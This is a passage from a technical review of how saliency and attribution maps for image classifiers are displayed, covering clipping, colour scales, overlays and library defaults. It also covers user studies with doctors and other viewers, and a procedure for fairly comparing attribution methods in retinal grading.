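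Sundararajan and colleagues use two standard image operations to make a speckled map clearer. Closing fills small holes in the highlighted areas, so it can highlight healthy tissue between two nearby hemorrhages. Opening removes small stray marks, but with a 5-by-5-pixel square it deletes any mark too narrow to contain that square, including a microaneurysm three pixels wide. The network may also rely on a texture that looks like noise, and a cleaned-up picture would hide this. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore suggest making the clean-up a separate setting that users can adjust.

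Blurring is another option. TruLens' *Visualization Methods*, the guide to a library for explaining models, offers it as a way to draw attention to regions instead of single pixels. Blurring spreads attribution onto pixels that had none. It can also erase an edge with positive values on one side and negative values on the other, because the values cancel. Dropping the sign before blurring preserves the edge.

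Software packages also differ in how they enlarge a Grad-CAM map. caiivs, a small package that draws its pictures with the Captum library, uses bilinear interpolation, while Julia-XAI's Julia package *VisionHeatmaps.jl* uses Lanczos interpolation by default.

### Choosing colours

A signed map needs a diverging colour scale, with a neutral colour at zero and a different colour on each side. An unsigned map needs a sequential scale, which gets stronger or lighter as the values rise.

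*Visualizing Results*, the guide to the attribution library Zennit, shows how a color scale that doesn't match the data can mislead. Its example plots values from −0.5 to 1.0 on a scale from blue through white to red. If the software stretches the scale from the minimum to the maximum, white falls at 0.25, so pixels with zero attribution turn pale blue and the attribution looks mostly negative. A symmetric range from −1.0 to 1.0 puts white at zero. The guide recommends the symmetric range for signed data, but Zennit defaults to the blue-white-red scale and the minimum-to-maximum range, which together cause this problem.

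The same colour can also have opposite meanings. Red marks evidence for the class in Julia-XAI's pictures for methods such as Gradient × Input, but evidence against it in Captum's signed pictures, which use green for positive values. Many colour-blind people have trouble telling red from green, so blue and orange are a safer pair for signed maps. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* describes viridis, a sequential scale from blue through green to yellow, as easier for colour-blind people to see and perceptually uniform, which means that equal steps in value look like equal steps in colour.

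### Adding the photograph

An overlay blends the map with the photograph:

displayed value = opacity × map + (1 − opacity) × photograph

When an attribution map overlays an image at an opacity of 0.5, a map value of 0.6 produces 0.4 over dark tissue with a brightness of 0.2, but 0.7 over bright tissue with a brightness of 0.8. The same attribution therefore looks different in the two places. Sundararajan and colleagues turn the photograph grey first so that its colours don't mix with the map's, but they concede that viewers still can't see the original clearly. This is a particular problem for doctors, who also need the original colours.

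A mask multiplies the photograph by the attribution map, so only highlighted regions remain visible. A hemorrhage with a brightness of 0.2 and the maximum attribution of 1 is displayed at 0.2, while healthy tissue with a brightness of 0.6 and an attribution of 0.5 is displayed at 0.3 and looks more important. Payne and colleagues call such pictures extremely misleading because they resemble the photograph whatever the attribution contains. The formula for integrated gradients already includes a multiplication, so masking adds a second one.

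Outlines leave most of the photograph uncovered. Sundararajan and colleagues group all non-zero pixels into connected regions, add up the attribution in each, and outline the regions with the highest totals. This gives good layer separation and clarity but hides differences within a region. Large, weak regions can also displace small, strong ones. For example, a region of 1,000 pixels with values of 0.01 has a total of 10, while a microaneurysm of 10 pixels with values of 0.5 has a total of 5, so a display that keeps only one region omits the microaneurysm.

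In an interactive display, the doctor could switch between the photograph and the map with a click, which avoids most of these problems. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) found that both the type of display and the range of values shown affect how people perceive an attribution.

### What the software does by default

The table gives the default displays, as of mid-2026, for Captum (Meta's attribution library for PyTorch), Vertex AI (Google's cloud service for machine learning) and Julia-XAI (a family of packages for the Julia language). Google Cloud's *Class Visualization (1.144.0)* lists the numerical defaults for Vertex AI, and a newer edition of Julia-XAI's *Getting started* guide describes the current Julia steps. The Julia rows apply when the user passes in a plain array of numbers.

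| Software | Channels | Sign | Clipping | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Sum | Absolute value | Strongest pixels holding 2% of the total | White to blue, no photograph |
| Google Cloud, integrated gradients | Not stated | Positive only | 62nd and 99.9th percentiles | Pink-green scale, outlines, no overlay |
| Google Cloud, XRAI | Not stated | Positive only | 62nd and 99.9th percentiles | Viridis, no overlay |
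| Julia-XAI, older version | Sum | Kept | None | Blue-white-red, zero at the centre |
| Julia-XAI, newer version | Norm | Dropped | None | Sequential scale named batlow |

Captum's 2% is a share of the total attribution, not of the pixels. In the fireboat example, the strongest 500 pixels held 7.7% of the total, so the strongest 2% came from at most 500 × 2/7.7, or about 130 pixels. Clipping at the 99th percentile would affect about 10,000 pixels. If a report mentions only "2% clipping", readers can't tell which kind of limit was used, and the two would produce very different pictures.

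Google Cloud also unclearly describes the upper limit as excluding values above the 99.9th percentile from the highlighted areas. Taken literally, this would leave the strongest 262 pixels of a 512 × 512 photograph unmarked, whereas ordinary clipping would show them at full strength. The example settings in Google Cloud's *Configure feature-based visualization settings* differ from the defaults. They raise the lower limit for integrated gradients to the 70th percentile, remove clipping for XRAI, and place both over a grey photograph.

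In two of the three libraries, the default display depends on the attribution method. Vertex AI uses outlines and a pink-green scale for integrated gradients but a blue-to-yellow scale for XRAI. When the user computes and draws an explanation in one step, Julia-XAI shows the plain gradient in greyscale and Gradient × Input in blue, white and red. Captum's defaults depend on which sign of attribution the user selects, not on the method, and Seldon documents a function with the same defaults.

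These presets are useful because signed and unsigned maps need different colours, but they would bias a side-by-side comparison. If doctors preferred XRAI to integrated gradients in Vertex AI's default pictures, nobody could tell whether they preferred the method or the colours.

The team should export the raw arrays and draw them all with the same explicit settings. Even then, the same percentile limit can show a different share of the total attribution in a speckled map than in a smooth one. It would be fairer to adjust the limit for each method until every display shows the same share, such as 75%, and the team should then report the limits and the share.

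### What a report should state

Tětková and colleagues warn that experiments generally can't be compared without careful documentation of their settings. A report should list those settings along with the library's name and version, because users can override the defaults. It should also include the raw array, since readers can't recover the original values from a merged and clipped picture. Sundararajan and colleagues say the picture itself should show the class name, the prediction score and an explanation of what the signs of the attributions mean.

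The last column shows how the retinal team might fill in such a record.

| Setting | What to state | Retinal example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Method, baseline, target, software version | Integrated gradients, blurred baseline, logit for grade 3 minus logit for grade 2, version number |
| Channels | Merging rule, and whether it comes before or after any absolute value | Sum, no absolute value |
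| Sign | Positive, negative, both or absolute | Both |
| Scale | Per image or shared, numerical limits, position of zero | Shared by all eyes, symmetric around zero, limit given as a number |
| Clipping | Upper and lower limits, what they are a percentage of, what happens to values outside them | 99th percentile of absolute values inside the retina; larger values set to the limit; no lower cut |
| Enlarging and smoothing | Interpolation, blur radius, size and order of any clean-up operations | None |
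| Colours | Colour scale, meaning of each end, colour bar | Blue for grade 2, white for zero, orange for grade 3, numbered colour bar |
| Photograph | Overlay and opacity, mask, or outlines with the number of regions | Colour photograph and map in the same position, with a button to switch |
| Coverage | Share of the total attribution visible, and what counts as visible | Share held by pixels at one-fifth of full strength or more |

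## How the display changes what people prefer and conclude

To find out how a display affects people, researchers have to draw the same attribution in several ways and change nothing else. Two studies come close to this, while others also change something else, such as the wording of the network's answer. The studies also measure different outcomes: which display people prefer, what they see in it, and what they decide using it.

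### What people prefer

Sundararajan and colleagues ran two experiments with five board-certified ophthalmologists, using integrated gradients on retinal photographs. Two of the five judged each image independently. Each doctor first graded the plain photograph for diabetic retinopathy, then saw two displays of the same attribution side by side, in random order, and chose the one that better supported the evaluation. Doctors could also tick reasons, such as a display missing important features or highlighting irrelevant ones.

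The first experiment used 87 images to compare the plain display with a clipped one that capped values at the 95th percentile and cut off those below the 30th. Doctors preferred the plain display by about 2 to 1. They complained more often about missed important features with the plain display and about irrelevant highlighted features with the clipped one. In the third of cases where they preferred the clipped display, it was largely because the plain one missed features. When the plain display already covered the essential lesions, doctors saw little use in the extra features that clipping revealed. Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that their clipping limits were probably too aggressive, and suggest giving users a slider.

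The second experiment compared the clipped display with outlines of the most important regions on 51 images, and doctors preferred the outlines by about 2 to 1. In 31 of the 36 judgements that went against the outlines (86%), doctors said the outlines had missed important features. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the clean-up step before outlining removed those features.

In both experiments, the doctors preferred the display that missed more features. These doctors apparently tolerated omissions better than clutter. But each experiment changed several things. Clipping altered both ends of the scale, so the doctors may have disliked the upper limit, the lower one or both. Outlines remove noise but also leave more of the photograph uncovered, and the doctors may have preferred them for either reason.

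The results don't show which of the three displays is best, because the doctors had no time to compare the plain display with the outlines. Preferences for a single image would be even weaker evidence, since both ophthalmologists preferred the clipped display for the severely diseased eye that Sundararajan and colleagues use as their example, contrary to the overall result.

The margins are also less certain than they look, because the analysis treats every judgement as independent. Two judgements for each of 51 images make 102, of which the outlines won 66, or 65%, if every doctor answered. With independent judgements, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to 74%. But a doctor who likes outlines will probably choose them again and again. A standard correction divides the number of judgements by

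1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of judgements per doctor and ρ measures how similar one doctor's choices are to each other. Here m is about 20. If ρ were 0.1, the divisor would be about 2.9, and the 102 judgements would carry as much information as 35 independent ones. The interval would then run from 49% to 81%, which includes an even split. The true ρ is unknown, but five doctors are too few to establish what ophthalmologists in general prefer.

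Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, studied sliders and other interactive displays. They recruited 24 people with varying experience of machine learning and birdwatching, and showed them mock-up explanations for a model that identifies birds. Some of the mock-ups were heatmaps, while others scored named features such as "wings" or pointed to similar regions in training images. Each type came in four versions:

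- Static: an ordinary picture.
- Filtering: a slider that hides or reveals parts of the explanation according to their importance.
- Overlays: labels or markers that appear when the user moves the cursor over the explanation and connect it to parts of the bird.
- Counterfactuals: menus that change the bird's features, after which the prediction and the explanation update.

Participants tried each of the 12 combinations for about two minutes and had to identify the most and least important parts of the bird. In the final rankings, they significantly preferred overlays to both the static version and counterfactuals. The paper reports no significant preference for filtering over the static version, although 12 people said the slider made explanations less overwhelming. With counterfactuals, participants could create 64 different birds using six menus, and in 61 of 72 trials they changed one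 feature at a time to keep track of the effects. Twelve people found counterfactuals overwhelming, but 20 found them useful for understanding how the model reasoned.

Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the four versions, so overlays may be popular for reasons that have little to do with the model. The labels on a heatmap name parts of the bird, and eight participants valued overlays as a quick way to find those names. Panigrahi and colleagues also warn that their versions are not directly comparable. For instance, the heatmap slider added a control but also replaced the colour scale with a plain mask.

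### What people see in the same map

The display can change how people read an attribution even when they don't prefer one display to another. Zhao, Li and Berger, in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked 90 people whether Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-50 matched an object in a photograph. Thirty people saw the maps as masks, which mark every pixel above a threshold. Another 30 saw contours, five lines that each connect points of equal value, and the other 30 saw heatmaps.

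Each participant completed 60 trials. In each trial, they saw nine versions of one map, all in the same type of display but with different thresholds or colour limits. They selected every version that captured the object well, so each trial produced a count from zero to nine. Participants were instructed to consider whether the highlighted region covered most of the object, stayed mostly within it, and included its most characteristic parts.

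Zhao and colleagues measured the actual match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the object and the map's strong region share, divided by the area that they cover together. They counted a pixel as part of the strong region if its value was above the midpoint between the map's lowest and highest values. The type of display had no significant effect by itself, but it changed how strongly people responded to a better match:

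| Display | Extra versions accepted as IoU rises from 0 to 1 | Versions accepted when the map overestimates the object |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 4.36 | 2.63 |
| Contour | 8.53 | 4.24 |
| Heatmap | 7.96 | 3.90 |

When IoU rose by 0.2, participants accepted about 0.9 more versions with masks, 1.7 more with contours and 1.6 more with heatmaps. The difference between contours and heatmaps was not significant. A mask gives every marked pixel the same weight, while contours and heatmaps let people discount the weaker parts of a map. One participant who saw heatmaps of a polar bear accepted six versions and seemed to ignore the fainter regions around the animal. Another, who saw masks of the same map, accepted only three.

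The type of mismatch mattered too. Suppose an object covers 100 pixels, the strong region covers 400, and they share 90. The IoU is 90/410, or 0.22, and the map overestimates the object. If the two sizes are swapped and the overlap stays at 90, the IoU is the same but the map underestimates the object. People accepted an average of 3.59 versions of overestimating maps and 2.41 of underestimating ones. They were evidently more forgiving of a map that extended beyond the object than of one that left out part of it. An overlap score such as IoU treats the two errors alike, so it can't replace human judgement here.

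People also accepted fewer versions of a map when its values were widely spread than when it had a few sharply defined strong regions, especially if the map overestimated the object. Part of this effect comes from how the study counts responses. A sharply defined map looks much the same at all nine settings, so someone who accepts one version will probably accept most of the others. Zhao and colleagues expected the effect to differ between displays but found no significant difference.

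Contours seemed to take more mental effort than heatmaps, with average ratings of 5.6 and 4.97 on a standard workload questionnaire. This difference is uncertain because each group had 30 people and each average has a margin of about 0.47.

These results don't measure preference, because each participant saw only one type of display (masks, contours or heatmaps) and judged whether it matched an object. More acceptances also don't show that a display is better. Heatmaps may help people see correctly that the strongest evidence lies on the object, or they may make people too lenient towards a poor map, and the study had no correct answers against which to check. The participants had little or unknown experience of AI and saw smooth Grad-CAM maps, so ophthalmologists might respond differently to the speckled maps of integrated gradients.

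### What people decide

Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence-based XAI*, measured whether doctors reached the right diagnosis. Eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists looked for fractures in 18 X-rays of the spine, with a network's answer and a Grad-CAM map to help them. One group saw the maps on a traditional red-blue scale, and the other saw "semantic" colours, where the map was red if the network had found a fracture and blue if not, with stronger colour for greater importance. The idea came from a physician in an earlier study, who pointed out that traditional colours don't show at a glance which class the network predicted.

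The doctors with semantic colours were 4.9 percentage points less accurate (adjusted p = 0.001). The gap was 9.7 points among doctors with less than five years of experience. Among more experienced doctors, it was 4.1 points and not significant. A plausible suggestion from a user may therefore have made diagnoses worse.

The groups also differed in how they learned the network's answer. Doctors with traditional colours read it as text, while the others had to infer it from the colour of the map. The text may have helped as much as the colours did.

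The p-value also overstates the certainty. Over 18 X-rays, 4.9 points is less than one extra correct diagnosis per doctor. Famiglini and colleagues drew enlarged samples of 100 from the accuracy values of only 16 doctors, which makes a chance difference look more certain than it is. A rough check is possible because the paper gives the gap as 1.009 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 4.9 points. If each group had eight doctors, the standard error of the difference is

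4.9 × √(1/8 + 1/8) ≈ 2.4 points

An ordinary 95% confidence interval would then run from about −0.3 to 10 points, which just includes zero. The result justifies testing semantic colours carefully before using them, but it doesn't establish that they do harm.

The same doctors also saw maps from two layers of the network, which changes the attribution itself as well as its display. Their accuracy was 4.1 points higher with maps from the earlier layer, and this gap grew to 13.4 points when the network had predicted a fracture. Famiglini and colleagues suggest that the earlier layer's maps marked the critical parts of the vertebrae more precisely. But every doctor saw the same nine X-rays with maps from the earlier layer and the same nine others with maps from the later layer, so part of the gap may come from the X-rays. The doctors' difficulty ratings did not differ significantly between the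 two sets (p = 0.175), which is weak evidence that the sets were equally hard.

Cabitza, who also worked on that study, later compared the two layers by clinical relevance. *Spot the Relevance* (Cabitza, 2026) reports that maps from the later layer scored significantly higher, though all the maps fell short of experts' own annotations. This result and the earlier one can both be true because relevance and diagnostic accuracy are different outcomes. If they are, the map that looks more relevant is not the one that leads to better diagnoses.

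Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, tested colour scales on 455 online workers, 78 of whom reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness. Each person saw heatmaps from one of three attribution methods (LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME) for 16 images and judged whether the classifier's prediction was correct. The heatmaps used three colour scales: blue-white-red; Coolwarm, which also runs from blue to red; and Cividis, designed for people with colour vision deficiency.

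Average accuracy was 51.4%, barely better than guessing, while average confidence was 73%. Participants accepted about 70% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones, assuming "correct" counts as the positive answer. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people with and without impaired vision on any of the scales. This doesn't show that colours are irrelevant to decisions, because changing the colours can't help if none of the heatmaps gives people the information they need for the task.

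People with impaired vision reported lower confidence, more effort and less efficiency than people without an impairment. The table gives the size of each gap, where 0 means no difference. A gap of 0.52 means that, ignoring ties, the person without an impairment gave the more favourable answer in about 76% of random pairs with one person from each group.

| Colour scale | Confidence | Effort | Efficiency |
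|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-white-red | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Labarta and colleagues conclude that an accessible colour scale doesn't close the gap between the two groups and may widen it. Their tests don't support the second claim, because they compare the groups within each scale but never compare the scales with each other. The sample sizes are also doubtful. The paper lists all 455 people for every scale, but a gap of 0.46 in a sample that large would have a p-value far below the reported 0.0016. The p-values fit the full sample for blue-white-red but only about a quarter of it for the other two scales, so the larger gaps may come from a smaller and different set of people. These results give the retinal team no good reason to give up colours that colour-blind doctors can distinguish.

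Together, these experiments give good evidence that the display changes what people see in a map, reasonable evidence that it changes what they prefer, and much weaker evidence that it changes their decisions.

### Displays that confirm what the viewer believes

People may prefer a display simply because it matches what they already concluded. Sundararajan and colleagues used preference as their standard because they had no correct answer to compare the displays with, and they acknowledge that doctors' accuracy when using the displays would have been a better measure. They hoped to limit confirmation bias by choosing a task in which doctors could find all the relevant lesions themselves. But the doctors graded each eye before choosing the display that better supported their evaluation, which clearly favored a display that marked the lesions they had just found.

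The reasons doctors gave for their choices have the same weakness. A doctor will call a highlight irrelevant if it isn't a known sign of disease, even if the network relied on it, and will say the display missed a lesion even if the network ignored that lesion. The camera notch that exposed a possible fault in the network appeared in a clipped display, the type doctors liked less overall, and a doctor could fairly have ticked "irrelevant features" for it.

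Voting therefore penalises marks that could reveal a fault. Suppose the network relies on the notch in 10 of 100 eyes. A display that leaves the notch unmarked looks tidier in those 10 eyes and no worse in the other 90, so it could win the vote while concealing the problem. Doctors can notice when a display omits a lesion they know about, but they don't expect the notch to be marked, so they wouldn't notice that the mark is missing.

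*User-Centric Enhancements to Explainable AI Algorithms for Image Classification*, by Soltani, Kaufman and Pazzani, changes the attribution itself in two ways to make explanations resemble those of experts. Averaged LIME takes the mean of the LIME maps from 11 runs of the network. Contrasting LIME subtracts the map for a similar species to mark what distinguishes, for example, a western grebe from a Clark's grebe.

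Twenty-six expert birdwatchers compared the averaged version with standard LIME, and 19 others compared the contrasting version with standard LIME. Both groups saw 24 photographs twice, once with each kind of map. They identified the species from ten options and rated from 1 to 7 whether the highlighting "emphasizes the areas of the bird that I think are important for identification". They also rated whether they would recommend the highlighting to help identify the bird. The table gives median ratings and average accuracy for each version beside the same group's results for standard LIME.

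| Measure | LIME | Averaged LIME | LIME | Contrasting LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasizes important areas | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Would recommend it | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Species identified correctly | 90.1% | 91.3% | 84.9% | 86.0% |

All four increases in the ratings were statistically significant, but neither change in accuracy was. The experts already identified 85% to 90% of the birds, which left little room to improve, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit. It still shows that ratings can rise without a measurable gain in accuracy.

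For the first rating, viewers judge directly whether the map agrees with them, and averaging can produce that agreement artificially. Suppose six of the 11 networks use only the wing and five use only the head. The averaged map gives the wing 0.55 and the head 0.45, which would please an expert who looks at both, even though no single network uses both. Such a map may be acceptable in a guide for teaching people to recognise birds, but not as an explanation of one network's prediction. Contrasting LIME avoids this problem because it can be applied to a single network, although it addresses a narrower question.

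Changing only the display can have a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues found that people preferred a low threshold for maps that underestimated the object and a high threshold for maps that overestimated it. As the task required, people chose the setting at which the map best fitted the object. Zhao and colleagues then built a prototype that lets a designer move a slider and see how likely viewers are to agree that the map matches the object. They say the prototype doesn't identify the best setting. But a designer who always chose the setting with the highest predicted agreement would make every map look as if the network had used the object, even when it had used the background.

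Giving doctors the slider, as Sundararajan and colleagues suggest, doesn't remove this risk, because a doctor could adjust the display until it showed only the lesions they expected. Panigrahi and colleagues similarly warn that users might keep editing counterfactuals until the explanation matches what they already believe. A slider is safer if it starts at a fixed setting and the doctor records a first impression before moving it.

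Leaving displays cluttered to avoid pleasing people is also a mistake, because a doctor who ignores an unreadable map won't notice the notch in it. Some evidence suggests that heatmaps can also make people more critical. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which radiologists worked with manipulated AI results. Among the least experienced readers, the rate of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice when it is wrong, fell from 41.7% to 20.0% when heatmaps were available. About one in five manipulated cases still led to a biased decision across all readers, and about one in six among the most experienced.

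The heatmaps may have helped by marking places that made no sense for the supposed finding. If so, a display that hides such places would remove the benefit. The experiment can't confirm this because it only compared showing heatmaps with showing none, and didn't test different ways of displaying them.

### Comparing displays without rewarding agreement

The retinal team can reduce the risk by choosing the limits and line widths on one set of eyes, using legibility criteria such as coverage and the visibility of small features rather than whether the highlights look right. It should then apply the same settings to every new eye, even when a highlight looks wrong.

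The test should compare every pair of the three displays (plain, clipped and outlined) and include eyes that the network graded wrongly. It should also include displays, drawn with the same settings, from the copy of the network that the team trained with a planted mark. For each eye, the doctor would see one display and say what the network seems to have used and whether to accept its grade. The doctor would compare displays side by side and state a preference only after finishing all the eyes.

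Adding doctors provides more information than having each doctor judge more eyes. With ρ at 0.1 again, 200 judgements from five doctors, 40 each, carry as much information as about 41 independent judgements, while 200 from 20 doctors, 10 each, carry as much as about 105. If doctors prefer one display but detect the planted mark more often with another, the team should use the one with the higher detection rate.

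## Comparing methods by user preference

To rank attribution methods by user preference, researchers have to display them all in the same way. Most studies instead show each method in its usual style, so users may prefer one method only for its sharper edges or its colours.

### Six methods on Mechanical Turk

For *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare six explanation methods two at a time. The image study used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each of 15 comparisons, a worker saw a photograph, the network's prediction and two explanations, and chose the better explanation.

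LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM++, the plain gradient and Anchor mark parts of the photograph. Anchor looks for a region that is nearly always enough to produce the prediction. The sixth method, explanation by example, instead shows the training images whose activity in the network's last convolutional layer is most similar to the photograph's.

The last column of the table estimates how often each attribution method won against the other four. A fifth of each method's comparisons were with the examples, which won about 90% of the time. If every attribution method won the same 10.4% of its comparisons with the examples, then Grad-CAM++, which won 50.8% overall, won (5 × 50.8 − 10.4)/4, or about 61%, of its comparisons with the other attribution methods.

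| Method | Comparisons won (95% margin) | Estimate without the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation by example | 89.6% (± 2.6) | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% (± 4.5) | 61% |
| LIME | 47.7% (± 4.5) | 57% |
| Plain gradient | 39.4% (± 4.3) | 47% |
| Anchor | 38.9% (± 4.3) | 46% |
| SHAP | 33.7% (± 4.3) | 40% |

Users preferred examples by a large margin, but that does little to help choose an attribution method, because similar training images don't show which part of the photograph being classified raised the score. The examples usually showed the predicted class in a similar position and size, so users may have found them convincing simply because they matched the label.

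Jeyakumar and colleagues found that users preferred Grad-CAM++ and LIME to the other attribution methods, with no clear difference between the two. But users were judging each method together with its display. The researchers used a toolkit's own display unchanged if it had one, and made their own pictures only for the other methods. Their parallel study of short texts suggests that the display can affect preferences, because LIME won 70.4% of its comparisons there and they credit this partly to its visual interface.

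SHAP's last place shows that choosing by vote can rule out a strong candidate. For images, Jeyakumar and colleagues used SHAP's GradientExplainer, which implements Expected Gradients, a method Klein and colleagues recommended after their technical tests. The two studies used different networks and photographs, so their results don't contradict each other. Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest that one reason for such results is that people may want to see the aeroplane highlighted even when the network relied on the sky.

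The network also made mistakes (its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 87.8%), so participants probably saw some wrong predictions. The published percentages don't separate these from the correct ones.

### Sharp regions and blurred ones

Rashid and colleagues controlled more of the set-up in their ShapBPT study. They recruited 20 graduate students with a background in machine learning but no detailed knowledge of explanation methods. Each student ranked four maps for each of the same four photographs: a butterfly, a ladybug, a street sign and a bench. The maps were unlabeled, and their positions changed from one photograph to the next.

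| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| SHAP with rectangles | 6% | 3.24 |

Only ShapBPT's lead over the rectangles was clearly significant. Its leads over Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) miss the usual 5% level. Rashid and colleagues describe the 80 rankings as independent, although each student supplied four. With 80 independent rankings and these averages, the Friedman test, which checks whether the methods' ranks differ at all, would give a value of about 51. The paper reports 19.56, which suggests that they combined each student's answers before running the test.

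Students said they preferred ShapBPT because its pictures were clear and crisp, with little noise and no blur, so they were judging the pictures at least partly by how they looked. ShapBPT's edges follow the colours of the photograph, and Grad-CAM's blur comes from enlarging a coarse grid, so neither the sharpness nor the blur reflects what the network learned. To find out how much the edges mattered, researchers could average the Grad-CAM map within ShapBPT's regions and repeat the vote. If Grad-CAM then got as many votes as ShapBPT, the students had mostly been voting for sharp edges.

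A larger study has the same problem. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) compute Shapley values for connected shapes, which they find by separating lighter from darker areas at many brightness levels. They tested 43 people using photographs from 150 ImageNet classes. Participants picked the most interpretable of three maps, choosing MorphoSHAP 60.1% of the time, ShapBPT 24.6% and Grad-CAM 15.2%. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that their shapes fit human perception better. That may well be true, but these shapes also take their edges from the photograph, so people might like them regardless of which parts of the photograph the network had used. In a separate task, participants named the object in a masked photograph slightly more often with Grad-CAM (91.7%) than with MorphoSHAP (89.7%).

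In both studies, the researchers' own method came first. Of the first choices that went to either ShapBPT or Grad-CAM, ShapBPT received 61% in the student study and 62% in the MorphoSHAP study, whose researchers had less at stake in that comparison. The preference for ShapBPT over Grad-CAM is therefore more credible than the preference for MorphoSHAP over both, although it applies only to the maps as these teams drew them.

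### Larger studies that measure something else

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) tested 58 people on three methods that explain a prediction through visual concepts, such as "yellow beak", but didn't measure which method they preferred. Participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and looked for the matching concept among five candidates. They succeeded 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD. These success rates measure how recognisable the concepts are, and the test didn't include Grad-CAM or any other ordinary attribution method. Participants also rated ConEx's concepts at about 8 out of 10 for clarity, meaning and fit with the class, but they rated no other method's concepts, so these scores can't show a preference between methods.

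*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) reports a study in which 200 people from 21 countries each inspected 31 heatmaps. Participants had to identify which target a heatmap referred to, rather than say which method they preferred.

*On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) comes closer to a preference ranking. The study applied seven methods to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to highlight the part of an artwork related to a word. For each of 14 combinations of artwork and word, 33 people marked the regions they considered relevant, then ranked the seven heatmaps by how well they matched those marks. CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and Score-CAM did best, while Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM did worst.

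This ranking explicitly measures plausibility, and an ordinary preference vote may measure much the same thing without anyone noticing. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) found that annotators tended to favour explanations similar to those they had written.

Schneider also reports how much participants agreed, using Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone gives the same ranking and 0 when there is no agreement. It reached 0.83 for the flowers in a Monet painting but was low for "lustful" in a portrait of a musician. An average over all the artworks would hide this difference. LeGrad's high rank could partly reflect the network it explained, if the survey used the same maps as the paper's tests of how well each method located objects. In those tests, LeGrad explained a transformer, while the other six methods explained a convolutional network.

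### A procedure for a fair comparison

The retinal team can avoid most of these problems with the following procedure:

1. Use one display for every method, with the same colours, scaling rule, overlay and visible share of the total attribution. All the maps should keep their signs or none should. The team's version of Grad-CAM has no ReLU, so it can appear in the same two colours as integrated gradients.
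2. If no single display suits every method, cross them. Every method then appears in every display, and doctors compare methods within each display.
3. Hide the method names. For *Learning to Scaffold* (2022), volunteers ranked four unnamed explanations in random order. They were acquaintances of the researchers, who considered the risk of bias low because the names were hidden. But anyone who has worked with Grad-CAM can recognise its smooth blobs, so the people who built or shortlisted the methods shouldn't vote.
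4. Randomise the order of the photographs and the side on which each method appears. Repeating a few pairs with the sides swapped shows how consistent each doctor is.
5. Include eyes that the network graded wrongly, and report them separately. The experiment in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Method* (2021) used misclassified images and showed maps for both the predicted and the true class. Participants rated whether the explanations were justified. That wording could reward a map that makes a mistake look reasonable, so the team should ask which picture better shows why the network gave its grade.
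6. Add controls that contain no information about the network. One is the photograph without a map, and another is the output of an edge detector in the same colours as the real maps. The experiments in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) used similar controls: one group saw no explanation, and another saw a map of what stands out in the image itself.
7. Decide in advance whose answers to exclude. Jeyakumar and colleagues removed people who answered too quickly or failed 20% of the checking questions.

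The edge-detector control is especially useful for methods such as ShapBPT and XRAI, whose outlines come from the photograph. If doctors like the edge map as much as a real attribution, their votes are not evidence that the attribution describes the network. Even if they prefer the real attribution, they may do so because it marks the lesions they expected.

### When the winner depends on the display

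Suppose doctors compare methods A and B in two displays, with equal numbers of comparisons in each. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Display | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 60% | 40% |
| Outlines | 40% | 60% |
| Both together | 50% | 50% |

Doctors clearly prefer A with heatmaps and B with outlines, so the winner in a study that used only one display would depend on which display it used. These preferences cancel out in the combined result of 50%, which doesn't mean that doctors are indifferent.

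The combined figure also depends on how often the researchers use each display. If heatmaps made up 80% of the comparisons, A would win 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% overall, even though no doctor had changed their mind. The team should therefore report the results for each display separately and treat each combination of method and display as one option. If the tests on the network favour B, the team can choose B and show it as outlines.

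### How many comparisons and how many people

Suppose the team wants to distinguish a true preference of 60% from an even split. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of independent comparisons is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power.

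Each of these 194 comparisons would have to come from a different person. If each person instead makes 20 comparisons and the correlation within a person is 0.1, the team has to multiply 194 by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, which gives about 563 comparisons, or 29 people.

| Comparisons per person | Correlation within a person | Total comparisons | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 194 | 194 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 369 | 37 |
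| 20 | 0.1 | 563 | 29 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 1,300 | 65 |

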